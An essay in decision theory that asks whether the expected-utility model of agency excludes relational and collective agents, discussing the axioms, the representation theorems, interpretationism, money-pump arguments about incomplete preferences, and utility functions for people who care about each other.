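# Whether the expected-utility model of an agent leaves out relational and collective agents

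## The expected-utility agent and three ways it might exclude others

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in philosophy and economics, of rational choice under uncertainty (*Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). It describes an agent by its beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and its desires, expressed as numbers called utilities. To value an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. An expected-utility agent chooses the option with the highest sum, using one fixed utility function. The theory has also shaped research on artificial intelligence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) identifies four theses about preferences in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. One is that rational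 agency consists in maximising expected utility.

The standard examples in expected-utility theory feature one person with settled wants, such as a gambler, a holidaymaker or a cook with an egg that may be bad. Many agents don't fit this description. A parent's wants may be hard to separate from her child's, a juror votes as the role requires, and a court decides cases although it has no brain. Whether the theory covers, distorts or excludes such agents depends on its assumptions, which are weaker in some respects and stronger in others than its critics tend to think.

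### Preferences, lotteries and four axioms

The theory began with gambling in the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average money payoff. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, because an extra coin brings less satisfaction to someone who already has many. He gave everyone the same utility function, the logarithm of their wealth. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead started from an agent's preferences, which can be anything as long as they are consistent, and derived the utilities from those.

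A preference here is a comparison between two options. A lottery is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Stefánsson stresses in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that this is a technical term, which also covers an operation that has succeeded for 99 per cent of a million similar patients. A traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result requires preferences like hers to satisfy four conditions, or axioms.

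- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Offered Bangkok or Amsterdam, the traveller can rank them or call it a tie.
- Transitivity: preferences carry over along a chain. Since she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.
- Continuity: for any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good. Some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is worth the same to her as Bangkok for certain.
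- Independence: adding the same extra possibility to both sides of a comparison does not reverse it. She prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home.

(Stefánsson lists a fifth condition, which other presentations fold into the set-up: two lotteries that give every outcome the same probability are equally good, however many coin tosses it takes to get there.)

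None of the four is beyond dispute. Completeness matters most for what follows, because its plausibility depends on what a preference is. If preferring something is just choosing it, completeness is easy to satisfy, since a person who must choose will choose something. But most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and on that view completeness is demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. It is doubtful that an agent must have a view on which is better.

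### What the theorem fixes and what it leaves free

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem, that is, a proof that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

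EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

where O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities.

We can give the traveller's utilities on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have utility 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and it describes her preferences equally well. The theorem fixes utility only up to the choice of zero point and unit, much as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

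So no outcome has an absolute utility, and the theorem gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's. Two travellers may rank every holiday and every lottery alike, with Cardiff first, even though one would love to go there and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build a group's preferences out of its members' preferences.

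Lara Buchak observes in *Decision Theory* that most people would rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150, although the gamble also averages $100, and that this preference does not seem irrational. Suppose a person's utility for a sum of money is its square root. The sure $100 has utility 10, and the gamble has expected utility ½ × 7.07 + ½ × 12.25, or about 9.66. She therefore takes the $100, and would accept any sure sum above about $93 in place of the gamble. If we multiply her utilities by four and add one, the figures become 41 and about 39.6, and she chooses the same way. A person whose utility rises in a straight line with money is indifferent between the gamble and the sure $100, and expected-utility theory allows both people's preferences as rational.

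The expected-utility model does rule out some combinations of choices. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the 1950s. One of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn. In the first choice, a person can have $2,400 for certain, or $2,500 on 33 of the tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. In the second, she can have $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option she picks. Independence requires her to disregard them. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first implies that 0.34u($2,400) is greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0) and the second implies the reverse.

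### Savage's addition

Unlike lotteries, most decisions don't come with given probabilities. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the result to cover them. He separated outcomes, which the agent cares about, from states of the world, which it is uncertain about and cannot control. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. His example is a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. If the egg is good, breaking it gives a six-egg omelette; if it is rotten, breaking it ruins the whole omelette.

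Savage saw that choices between bets reveal beliefs. The cook might be offered a choice between a bet that pays a prize if the egg is good and one that pays the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. If she prefers to bet on the egg, she thinks the egg is more than 50 per cent likely to be good, provided the prize is worth as much to her either way. Savage proved that when preferences over acts satisfy his six axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, together with a utility function whose zero point and unit can again be chosen freely. If the cook values a lost omelette at 0, a five-egg omelette at 0.9 and a six-egg omelette at 1, she should break the egg only if she is at least 90 per cent sure it is good.

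The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grant that the derived probabilities and utilities may differ from the agent's actual beliefs and desires, though they count the match as the best explanation of why the representation works. The theorem also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones, such as an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. No human being has preferences that extensive, so a court's or family's failure to meet this requirement is not evidence of a bias towards individuals.

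### Whose preferences, and about what

Neither theorem specifies who or what holds the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in an aside that "agent" usually means an individual person. But the axioms mention only options and a ranking of them, so the ranking could belong to a person, a committee or a thermostat.

The theorems also place no limits on what an agent can value. Buchak notes that utility can take any outcome as its input, and Savage took an outcome to include everything the agent cares about. A wish for a friend's recovery fits as easily as a wish for money, so the mathematics doesn't require the agent to be selfish, though critics sometimes claim it does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to this openness because the theory sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable, so a cruel agent can satisfy it perfectly.

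The theorems do fix the form of an agent's preferences. They require a single ranking that covers all the options and reflects everything the agent wants. If the model leaves out any agents, this requirement is the most likely reason.

### Three readings of the theory

How much an exclusion would matter depends on what the theory is for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, rational choice theory can be used to predict and explain behaviour or to advise agents what to do. A third use should be distinguished from both.

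Read as a description, the theory is a claim about what people and other agents actually choose. Allais's case is one of many counterexamples, and Buchak reports that researchers who study actual choices have largely given up expected utility for rival models. On this reading, an agent that does not fit the theory simply needs a different model.

The theory's position is much stronger when it is read as a standard of rationality, which concerns what an agent ought to prefer given its other preferences. According to Stefánsson, most economists still regard it as unchallenged in this role, though many philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out four standing difficulties: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. On this reading, a court whose rulings violated transitivity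 would still be an agent, but an irrational one.

The remaining reading treats the theory as a definition of agency, and it has two quite different sources. One is the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable. In the usage that followed, an economic agent is any entity that one can accurately describe as maximising a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* acknowledges that this is a tautology, but explains that theorists wanted a definition broad enough for game theory to apply to a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country. It also links the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires.

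The other source is a line of philosophers, from Frank Ramsey in the 1920s to Donald Davidson and David Lewis in the 1970s, who asked how anyone can work out what another person believes and wants from what she does. Their answer presupposes that her actions roughly maximise expected utility. Buchak imagines someone who usually carries an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50 per cent chance of rain, but once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. We infer what she wants from the coherent set of preferences that best fits her behaviour, and attribute the exception to carelessness. For some patterns of behaviour, though, no coherent set comes close to fitting, and the interpreter must conclude that the behaviour isn't intentional action.

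The constitutive claim is that coherence, or at least an approximation of it, is what makes something an agent. If so, anything that fails this test is not an agent at all. The claim needs its own argument, perhaps from the losses that incoherent agents risk (the "money pump"), and its test must be strict enough to rule something out. The representation theorems do not provide that argument, because they show only that coherent preferences have a certain numerical description, not that everything that acts has coherent preferences.

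### Relational, socially embedded and group agents

A relational agent is one whose identity, preferences or capacity to choose depend on its relationships. For example, a mother might turn down a job in another city because her son has finally settled at school. The dependence may be causal, in that having a child changed what she wants, as an illness or a war might have done. Or it may be constitutive, in that being this boy's mother is part of who she is, and the agent making the choice would not exist without the relationship. The causal version is common sense, and most of the philosophical dispute concerns the constitutive one.

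A socially embedded agent is one whose choices follow from norms, roles and expectations that exist only in a society. A juror may be convinced that the defendant did it and still vote to acquit because the prosecution has not proved its case. Her vote makes sense only in a society with courts, oaths and burdens of proof. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make such roles central to their alternative for AI, arguing that a system should answer to standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than to anyone's mere preferences.

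A group agent is an organised collective with beliefs, goals and actions of its own. A court, for example, hands down judgments, treats its earlier judgments as binding and carries on when its judges retire. People who act together without forming a group agent, such as two neighbours carrying a sofa upstairs, have only shared agency. The categories overlap, since one woman may be a mother, hold the office of judge and sit on a court.

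There are three separate ways in which the expected-utility model might leave such agents out.

The expected-utility model might fail to capture what relational and collective agents want. A utility function might fit someone's choices but misstate the reasons for them, such as a parent's concern for her child or a juror's reason for acquitting. This could happen even though outcomes may include anything, which seems to make those reasons easy to represent.

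The axioms of expected utility allow the agent to be something other than one individual, such as a group. The model might still exclude collective agents if real groups cannot satisfy the axioms while respecting their members' preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem on this question.

The model might also fail because of how an agent's wants are organised, if it cannot describe an agent that contains several standpoints. The parent with the job offer may rank the options one way as an engineer and the opposite way as a mother. A single utility function records the ranking she settles on, but not the two rankings that went into it. Similarly, one function might fit a court's rulings perfectly without representing the judges who dissented.

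## Does coherence define what an agent is?

A parent who cannot rank a job in another city against her son's schooling has incomplete preferences, so no utility function represents them. The constitutive claim implies that she falls short of being an agent in this respect. Few philosophers would say so outright, but it follows from premises that many of them have accepted in some form.

1. An agent is something that we can interpret as having beliefs and desires.
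2. We can interpret something in this way only if its behaviour forms a rational pattern, so that what it does makes sense given what it believes and wants.
3. The axioms of expected utility describe that pattern.
4. Therefore, the further something departs from the axioms, the less of an agent it is.

Beliefs and desires do have to make some sense of behaviour, as in the umbrella example, or there would be no point in attributing them. But the constitutive claim depends on a much stronger premise, that they must make sense of behaviour in the way the expected-utility axioms require.

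### From Ramsey to Dennett

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey inferred the strength of people's beliefs from their choices between bets, as Savage later did. He started from the theory that people do what they think most likely to get them what they want. In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), he dropped his psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

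Ramsey's method needs bets, which an experimenter has to describe in words the subject understands. Donald Davidson wanted a method that an interpreter could use without already knowing the subject's language. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that such an interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, and he looked to decision theory for a model of how to do it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* reconstructs his later method. The interpreter observes which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. From the pattern of the speaker's choices, he identifies her expression for "not both", from which he can construct the other logical connectives. He then uses decision theory to work out which sentences she believes, and assigns meanings that make as many of them true as possible.

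David Lewis treated everyday psychology as a theory that defines its own terms. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and typically causes aversion, and belief and desire are whatever states play the roles everyday psychology gives them. Lewis thought that decision theory sets out those roles systematically. He called it "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", in a passage that Thoma takes as her starting point in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). Adrian Piper notes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that on Lewis's definition a person's beliefs and desires need only "more or less conform" to the theory's principles. This qualification is needed because nobody conforms to them exactly, and it is why the argument's conclusion is stated in degrees.

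Daniel Dennett's intentional stance requires less than this. One could predict a chess program's next move from the electrical state of its circuits or from its code, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what a good player would do. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if predicting it this way works reliably. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson read him as holding that we project beliefs and desires onto what is fundamentally a physical system, whereas they take Lewis to hold that there is a fact about what Karla wants, which an interpreter could get wrong. Dennett relies on a general idea of what it would be rational to do, so he is committed to a rational pattern but not obviously to the four axioms.

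### A definition that requires maximising

Some recent work makes maximising expected utility a condition for agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) sets three conditions. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, including its own place in it, use the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action that maximises expected utility.

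Adlam and colleagues give the example of a person who weighs the exercise she would get by walking to campus against the risk of rain, and takes the bus if its expected utility is higher. They grant that people rarely make such calculations and often choose badly. They require only the ability to choose the best action reliably, which a person can have without always using it.

Adlam and colleagues compare this definition with a classification from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. A thermostat is a simple reflex agent, which responds to what it senses by a fixed rule. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps track of where it has been also has a model of its surroundings. A robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that gets the passenger there on time is a goal-based agent. If the taxi also weighs time against cost and comfort and picks the route with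 the best score, it is a utility-based agent, which is the kind Adlam and colleagues have in mind. They chose this concept of agency because it describes what people do when they deliberate, and they don't claim it is the only correct one.

They offer much better support for modelling and comparing than for maximising. They cite proofs that any system able to carry out long tasks in complex environments must in effect have a model of its environment, and experiments in which people feel more in control when their alternatives lead to different outcomes. They also cite philosophers of free will, including Harry Frankfurt on reflection about one's own motives and John Fischer and Mark Ravizza on responsiveness to reasons. An agent could do all of this without scoring every outcome on a single scale, and the taxi with a deadline does most of it.

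Their argument about physics does not seem to need the scale either. They argue that a purely quantum system could not be an agent, mainly because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and both modelling and deliberation require copies. They also show that even with unlimited copies, such a system could not compare its simulations of different actions and reliably carry out the best one. But an agent with incomplete preferences also has to compare actions and reject those that are clearly worse, so a weaker third condition would probably have supported their argument equally well.

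### What choices reveal about beliefs

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that decision theory cannot define what beliefs and desires are, as Davidson and Lewis thought it could. Its conditions would have to be mild enough for every ordinary person to meet, yet strong enough to let an interpreter work out what each person believes and wants. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing version of the theory meets both requirements.

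Davidson and Lewis relied on Richard Jeffrey's version, in which an agent attaches a probability and a utility to each proposition. Its conditions on preference are comparatively mild, but preferences that meet them fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, one proposition is that it will snow in London and Karla will have a successful career, and the other is the same except that the snow is in Copenhagen. We can add numbers to this example, on a scale where a proposition that is bound to be true has utility 0.

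| | London: probability | London: utility | Copenhagen: probability | Copenhagen: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interpretation | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Another | 0.28 | 2.86 | 0.275 | 0.91 |

Probability times utility is the same in both rows, 0.80 for London and 0.25 for Copenhagen. We get the second row by multiplying each probability by one plus a tenth of the utility and dividing the utility by the same number. If we do this for every proposition, Karla's preferences stay the same, as long as all her utilities are above −10. But she thinks the Copenhagen proposition is more likely in the first row and the London one is more likely in the second, and we couldn't tell from any choice she makes which row is right.

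Stronger axioms would remove the ambiguity, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that ordinary people don't come close to satisfying them and that even ideally rational people need not. A definition based on those axioms would produce what they call "false negatives", genuine beliefs and desires that it fails to count. The remaining option is to use information about preferences that the interpreter could not get from behaviour, which defeats the purpose.

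Their argument assumes there is a fact about which proposition Karla thinks more likely. Dennett could reply that if the two interpretations predict equally well, neither is more correct. This reply would not work for the false negatives, because an interpreter who found no beliefs or desires in ordinary people would predict their behavior very badly.

### The money pump

Perhaps agents have to be coherent because incoherence is ruinous. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent is willing to make one by one but that together leave it worse off by its own standards. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a new professor in 1955 who has three possible contracts. For the prestige, he prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant professorship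 to the full one, because it pays so much more. He starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges him $20 to switch to the assistant post, another $20 to switch to the associate post and another $20 to return to the full one. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

His preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity. The case against incomplete preferences is harder to make. Suppose the mother has been offered the job in the other city at $60,000 (A+). She prefers this to the same job at $59,000 (A), but staying where she is (B) seems to her neither better nor worse than the job at either salary.

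She isn't indifferent between the job and staying. If she were, an extra dollar of salary would make her take the job, just as someone indifferent between two $10 notes will take whichever comes with a coin. But even an extra $1,000 doesn't settle her choice. A gap in someone's preferences differs from a tie in this way, so having to choose does not make her preferences complete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the tests need not show any problem for rational choice.

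The pump takes two trades. First the mother gives up A+ for B, since staying is no worse than the job. Then she gives up B for A, since the job at $59,000 is no worse than staying. She ends up with A when she could have kept A+, and this can happen even if she knew from the start which trades she would be offered.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, replies that she can avoid the loss and keep her incomplete preferences if she never takes anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the job at $60,000, she will not take it at $59,000, so she stays where she is. This policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that she knows which trades are coming and thinks ahead, and that the preferences she does have are transitive. It could do so only by ruling out an option as worse than one she had turned down and leaving her with options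 that were worse still. Everything left would then be worse than the option she had turned down, and if she had thought ahead she would not have turned that option down.

(A simpler policy is to trade only for something strictly better. It also stops this pump, but it can cost her a gain. If she started with the job at $59,000 and could swap it for staying, and then staying for the job at $60,000, she would refuse the first trade and never get the raise.)

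One objection is that Thornley's policy makes her preferences complete after all, because once she has turned down $60,000, she acts as if she preferred staying to the job at $59,000. The objection holds for the options she has already turned down. But an agent would have to turn down a very wide range of options before its choices looked complete across all of them, and it might never do so.

Thornley also criticises a claim that was common in writing on AI safety, that theorems prove any agent that fails to maximise expected utility is liable to lose things it values for nothing. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about losses. The Dutch book arguments are, but they concern agents whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, and they place no conditions on preferences. The complete class theorem shows that the strategies no other strategy beats are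 those that maximise expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. It is possible to link losses to coherence by proving that if an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, and no series of switches that returns it to where it began can lose it money, then its preferences are transitive. But this proof also assumes complete preferences, because the agent has a price for every switch.

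### Gustafsson's defence

Gustafsson accepts that the two-trade pump does not force the mother to lose anything, because she can refuse the second trade. He therefore constructs a pump that forces a loss. In a version with her options, she starts with an offer of the job at $60,000 and receives four more offers in turn. Accepting any of them ends the series, and if she refuses all four, she keeps the job at $60,000.

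1. The job at $59,000.
2. The job at $58,000.
3. Staying in her present post.
4. Staying in her present post with a pay cut of $1,000.

She reasons backward from the last offer. She has no preference between staying with a pay cut and taking the job at $60,000, so she might accept the pay cut. Refusing the third offer, which is to stay on full pay, is therefore risky, and she doesn't prefer the job at $60,000 to staying on full pay. So she would accept the third offer. That makes the second offer a choice between the job at $58,000 and staying on full pay, and she might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, then, she could end up with $58,000 instead of $59,000, and she doesn't prefer staying on full pay to the job at $59,000. So she takes the job at $59,000, although she could have had $60,000 by refusing all four offers.

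The reasoning relies on a rule of precaution, which says that she should not pass up an option if doing so leads to a choice between a worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer to that worse version. Gustafsson derives this rule from several principles. One is that a series of choices can be irrational only if at least one choice in it is, assuming nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs and preferences. Another is that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. The most disputed is decision-tree separability, which says that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still open. In the two-trade pump, separability implies that the second trade is not irrational, since the job at $59,000 is no worse than staying. The first trade must therefore be irrational, whatever she does later.

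Thornley's policy violates separability because it lets past offers affect the mother's present choice. If she can trust herself not to accept staying with a pay cut after refusing to stay on full pay, she can safely refuse all four offers. Gustafsson replies that by then she can no longer stay on full pay, so the fact that she once could gives her no reason to refuse anything. He recognises that his argument would fail if rationality required an agent to stick to a rule for breaking such deadlocks, and he argues against resolute choice in a separate chapter.

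The sunk-cost objection is serious if the question is what the mother has reason to do at the last offer. It is less persuasive if she adopted the policy at the start because she could see that it would protect her. Thornley adds that an agent might follow the policy whether or not it had a reason to at each step. He wants to predict what advanced AI systems will do, and for that purpose it is enough that some of them might follow it.

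Whether completeness holds matters because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume it. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. He says the argument for continuity is not quite a money-pump argument. He has a good answer to the objection that no finite mind could rank every pair of options. Completeness requires only that an agent would arrive at a ranking if it compared the options, just as a calculator can work out a sum it hasn't stored. But the mother has compared her options and still has no ranking of them.

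Even if Gustafsson is right about all of this, he has not shown that coherence is what makes something an agent. He argues that the axioms are requirements of rationality, and only an agent can violate those. Taking $59,000 is a loss for the mother because she prefers $60,000, and giving up $60 is a loss for the professor because he would rather have kept it. If they did not already have preferences and act on them, they could not be exploited.

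### Everything maximises something

The axioms have so far looked too demanding to define agency, but in another way they are not demanding enough. Suppose the professor's utility function assigns 1 to the history in which he pays for three switches and ends up where he started, and 0 to every other history. Then he maximises his expected utility each time he hands over $20.

The same trick works for anything that behaves in any way at all. We can write down what the system would do in every situation it might meet and define a utility function over whole histories:

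u(h) = 1 if everything the system does in history h is what it would in fact do, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

By behaving as it does, the system gets an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, whatever the probabilities are. A stone rolling down a hill maximises this function. An even simpler example is a constant function. If every outcome has utility 5, every action has an expected utility of 5, so anything the system does maximises it. This function satisfies all four axioms, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete and transitive preferences.

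In the money pump, certain trades reveal incoherence only if the mother's outcome is the job at $59,000, however she came by it. If outcomes can be whole histories, then taking that job after turning down $60,000 is a different outcome from taking it when nothing better was available, and she can value the two differently.

The objection works only if preferences are just patterns of behaviour. Thoma explains that many economists understand them this way, which has the advantage of letting them apply the theory to rats and pigeons without settling anything about their psychology. For the philosophers who take preferences to be judgements, the mother's preferences are incomplete if, after thinking about it, she judges neither option better, even if a utility function fits her choices. But a defender of the constitutive claim who takes this view has to say what makes those judgements hers.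 The axioms were supposed to explain this, but they cannot if we must know her judgements before we can apply them.

Thoma raises a further difficulty for the philosophers' view, which is that people often have no attitudes as specific as the preferences in decision theory, even when they choose for good reasons. People usually explain choices by simple desires, such as wanting some coffee. The preferences in decision theory concern outcomes such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't running late, with enough left for one's flatmate. The more detail we put into outcomes to make someone's choices coherent, the less likely she is to have the preferences we attribute to her.

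### Two repairs and what they cost

One repair is to limit what a utility function can be about. We might say that the professor can care about money and prestige but not about the order in which he held his contracts. Under that rule, his trades are incoherent again. Even the test for gaps in the mother's preferences needs such a limit, because an observer must assume she would rather be paid more than less. Lewis's view allows such limits, because he thought interpretation also depends on other principles, such as that people's beliefs are reasonable given their evidence. If two very different interpretations still fitted a person equally well, he took this as a sign that we had not yet found all the principles.

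But once there are limits on content, those limits, rather than the axioms, determine who counts as an agent. Suppose a man refuses $100 to break a promise, but would accept $100 for doing the same thing if he had promised nothing. His choices are inconsistent if outcomes consist only of sums of money, but consistent if outcomes may include broken promises. An interpreter who allows only desires he finds intelligible may conclude that people with unfamiliar customs, or organisations with unfamiliar procedures, are incoherent when he has merely described their options badly.

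The other repair is to require that treating something as an agent helps us predict it. Dennett's example is a lectern. Saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there fits everything it does, but doesn't help us predict it, because we already knew it would stay where it was. The utility function over whole histories doesn't help either, because we cannot write it down until we know everything the system would do. By contrast, a short description of what the chess program wants and knows lets us predict its moves in positions that nobody has seen before.

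This is the better fix, because it excludes lecterns and stones without a list of permitted desires. But it makes agency a matter of degree, and makes it depend partly on what other ways of predicting behavior are available. Someone who could calculate the motion of every particle in the computer running the chess program might gain nothing by attributing desires to the program.

The greater problem for the constitutive claim is that other theories can also improve our predictions. Researchers now prefer rival models for actual choices, such as those in Allais's case, and these models still predict people by what they believe and want. If predictive success is the test, a person whose choices fit one of the rivals passes it as well as anyone else. A defender could say that expected utility remains a good approximation for such people, and it often does. But then the test is whether some account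 of a system's beliefs and desires predicts its behavior well, and expected utility is only one such account.

### Standard, evidence or definition

Much of the case for coherence as a standard of rationality still holds. The professor who pays $60 to end up where he started has made a mistake, on any ordinary view of what he cares about. Completeness is the axiom most open to doubt. The mother can protect herself without having complete preferences, and she is irrational only if decision-tree separability or a similar principle is true.

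Coherence can also be evidence of agency. If a robot taxi keeps finding quick and cheap routes as roads close and prices change, we have good reason to think it is pursuing speed and low cost, because a simple utility function keeps predicting what it does. Incoherence is much weaker evidence against agency. The mother's preferences have a gap, but we can still predict that she will take the higher of two salaries for the same job, and that she won't move if moving would make her son leave school and bring none of the benefits she hoped for.

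Strict coherence fails as a definition of agency because it includes lecterns unless there is a rule about outcomes, and a narrow rule excludes ordinary people. That leaves a looser definition, which counts something as an agent if we can predict its behaviour much better by attributing reasonably consistent beliefs and desires to it. This is close to Dennett's view. The philosopher Christian List defines an agent as something that represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on both. Neither definition mentions the axioms. The mother meets the looser definition even though her preferences are incomplete, and a committee that acts only when all its members agree might meet it too.

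## Can a utility function describe an agent constituted by its relationships?

Critics often object that the expected-utility agent is an isolated individual. Economists usually reply, correctly but incompletely, that utility can be about anything, including other people. The mother with the job offer breaks none of the axioms if she gives a lower utility to every outcome in which her son has to leave his school.

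The economist Gary Becker, in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, let other people's characteristics affect a person's utility and worked out what this implies for families and charitable giving. His best-known result about families is the Rotten Kid theorem. Suppose a mother always divides the family's money equally between herself and her selfish son, and he could gain $100 by doing something that costs her $300. The family would have $200 less to divide, so he would end up $100 poorer. He therefore behaves well even though he doesn't care about her.

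This family is easy to model because the mother loves her son but he does not love her. If he did, each one's happiness would depend on the other's, and it is not obvious that either would still have a well-defined utility function.

### Mutual affection

Suppose that Anna and Ben share a meal. Let x_A be what Anna's share is worth to her when she gives no thought to Ben, and x_B what Ben's share is worth to him when he gives no thought to her. Each also gains from the other's happiness, with a weight of a for Anna and b for Ben:

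U_A = x_A + a·U_B

U_B = x_B + b·U_A

If the weights are 0.5 and the shares are worth 6 to Anna and 3 to Ben, the only utilities that satisfy both equations are 10 for Anna (6 plus half of 8) and 8 for Ben (3 plus half of 10). We can also reach these numbers in rounds, starting with Anna at 6 and Ben at 3. Once each takes the other's happiness into account, they are at 7.5 and 6, then at 9 and 6.75, and the increases shrink as the two utilities approach 10 and 8. *Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison, 2011) defines utilities by a process of this kind. The economist Ted Bergstrom posed a similar puzzle in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, where Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other, and each can see how happy the other is.

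Substituting one equation into the other removes the circularity:

U_A = (x_A + a·x_B) / (1 − ab)

U_B = (x_B + b·x_A) / (1 − ab)

With weights of 0.5, Anna's utility is 4/3 of her own share plus 2/3 of Ben's. Her utility function now contains only the two shares, not Ben's happiness, so expected-utility theory can treat it like any other.

But Ben's weight b appears in Anna's function only in the denominator, where it changes the unit of her utility, and that unit is arbitrary. So as long as ab is less than 1, Anna ranks all divisions of the food in the same way whether Ben adores her or never thinks of her. Her choices about food therefore don't show whether he returns her love. They also don't distinguish her from a woman who is indifferent to Ben's happiness but likes to see him well fed. If Anna cares about being loved, as most people do, we have to add Ben's feelings to the outcomes.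 The theory allows this, but we couldn't have learned from those choices that it was necessary.

### When the feedback runs away

If both weights are 1, the equations usually have no solution. With shares of 6 and 3, Anna's utility would have to be 9 more than itself. If both weights are 2, there is a solution, but it implies that Anna and Ben would both prefer to eat less, even though they enjoy their food and love each other dearly. With the same shares, Anna's utility is −4 and Ben's is −5, and if Anna's share grows from 6 to 9, their utilities fall to −5 and −7.

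The economists Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call a solution of this type "absurd" and, following David Pearce, attribute it to feedback between the players' utilities. If Anna's share shrinks by 1, her utility falls by 1, which lowers Ben's by 2, which lowers Anna's by a further 4, and so on without end. The negative numbers satisfy the equations, but Anna and Ben could never reach them by reacting to each other. Jamison therefore does not accept them. In his version of the case, both payoffs are 1 and the equations give −1 for each player, but the players' repeated reactions send both utilities to infinity as each "gets happier and happier contemplating the situation".

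The formula gives sensible results for affectionate people only when ab is less than 1. This condition does not depend on the units of utility. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten, Anna's weight on Ben's utility falls to a tenth and Ben's weight on Anna's becomes ten times larger, so ab stays the same. The representation theorems provide no common unit for two people, and Jamison recognises that his model has to assume one. We can check whether ab is less than 1 without a common unit, but we need one to say that Anna cares about Ben half as much as about herself.

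Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to determine in general when people who care about one another's utilities have unique utility functions over who consumes what. For people who are fond of each other in the simple additive way that Anna and Ben are, the condition is that we can choose units in which each person's weights on other people add up to less than 1. Bergstrom extends the analysis to infinitely many people, which lets him study a family line in which each generation cares about the others.

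Affection need not be additive. Ray and Vohra borrow an example in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's, so either both utilities are 0 or both are 1. The same dinner can leave the couple both happy or both unhappy. A utility function over dinners can't describe the couple, though one over dinners and moods could.

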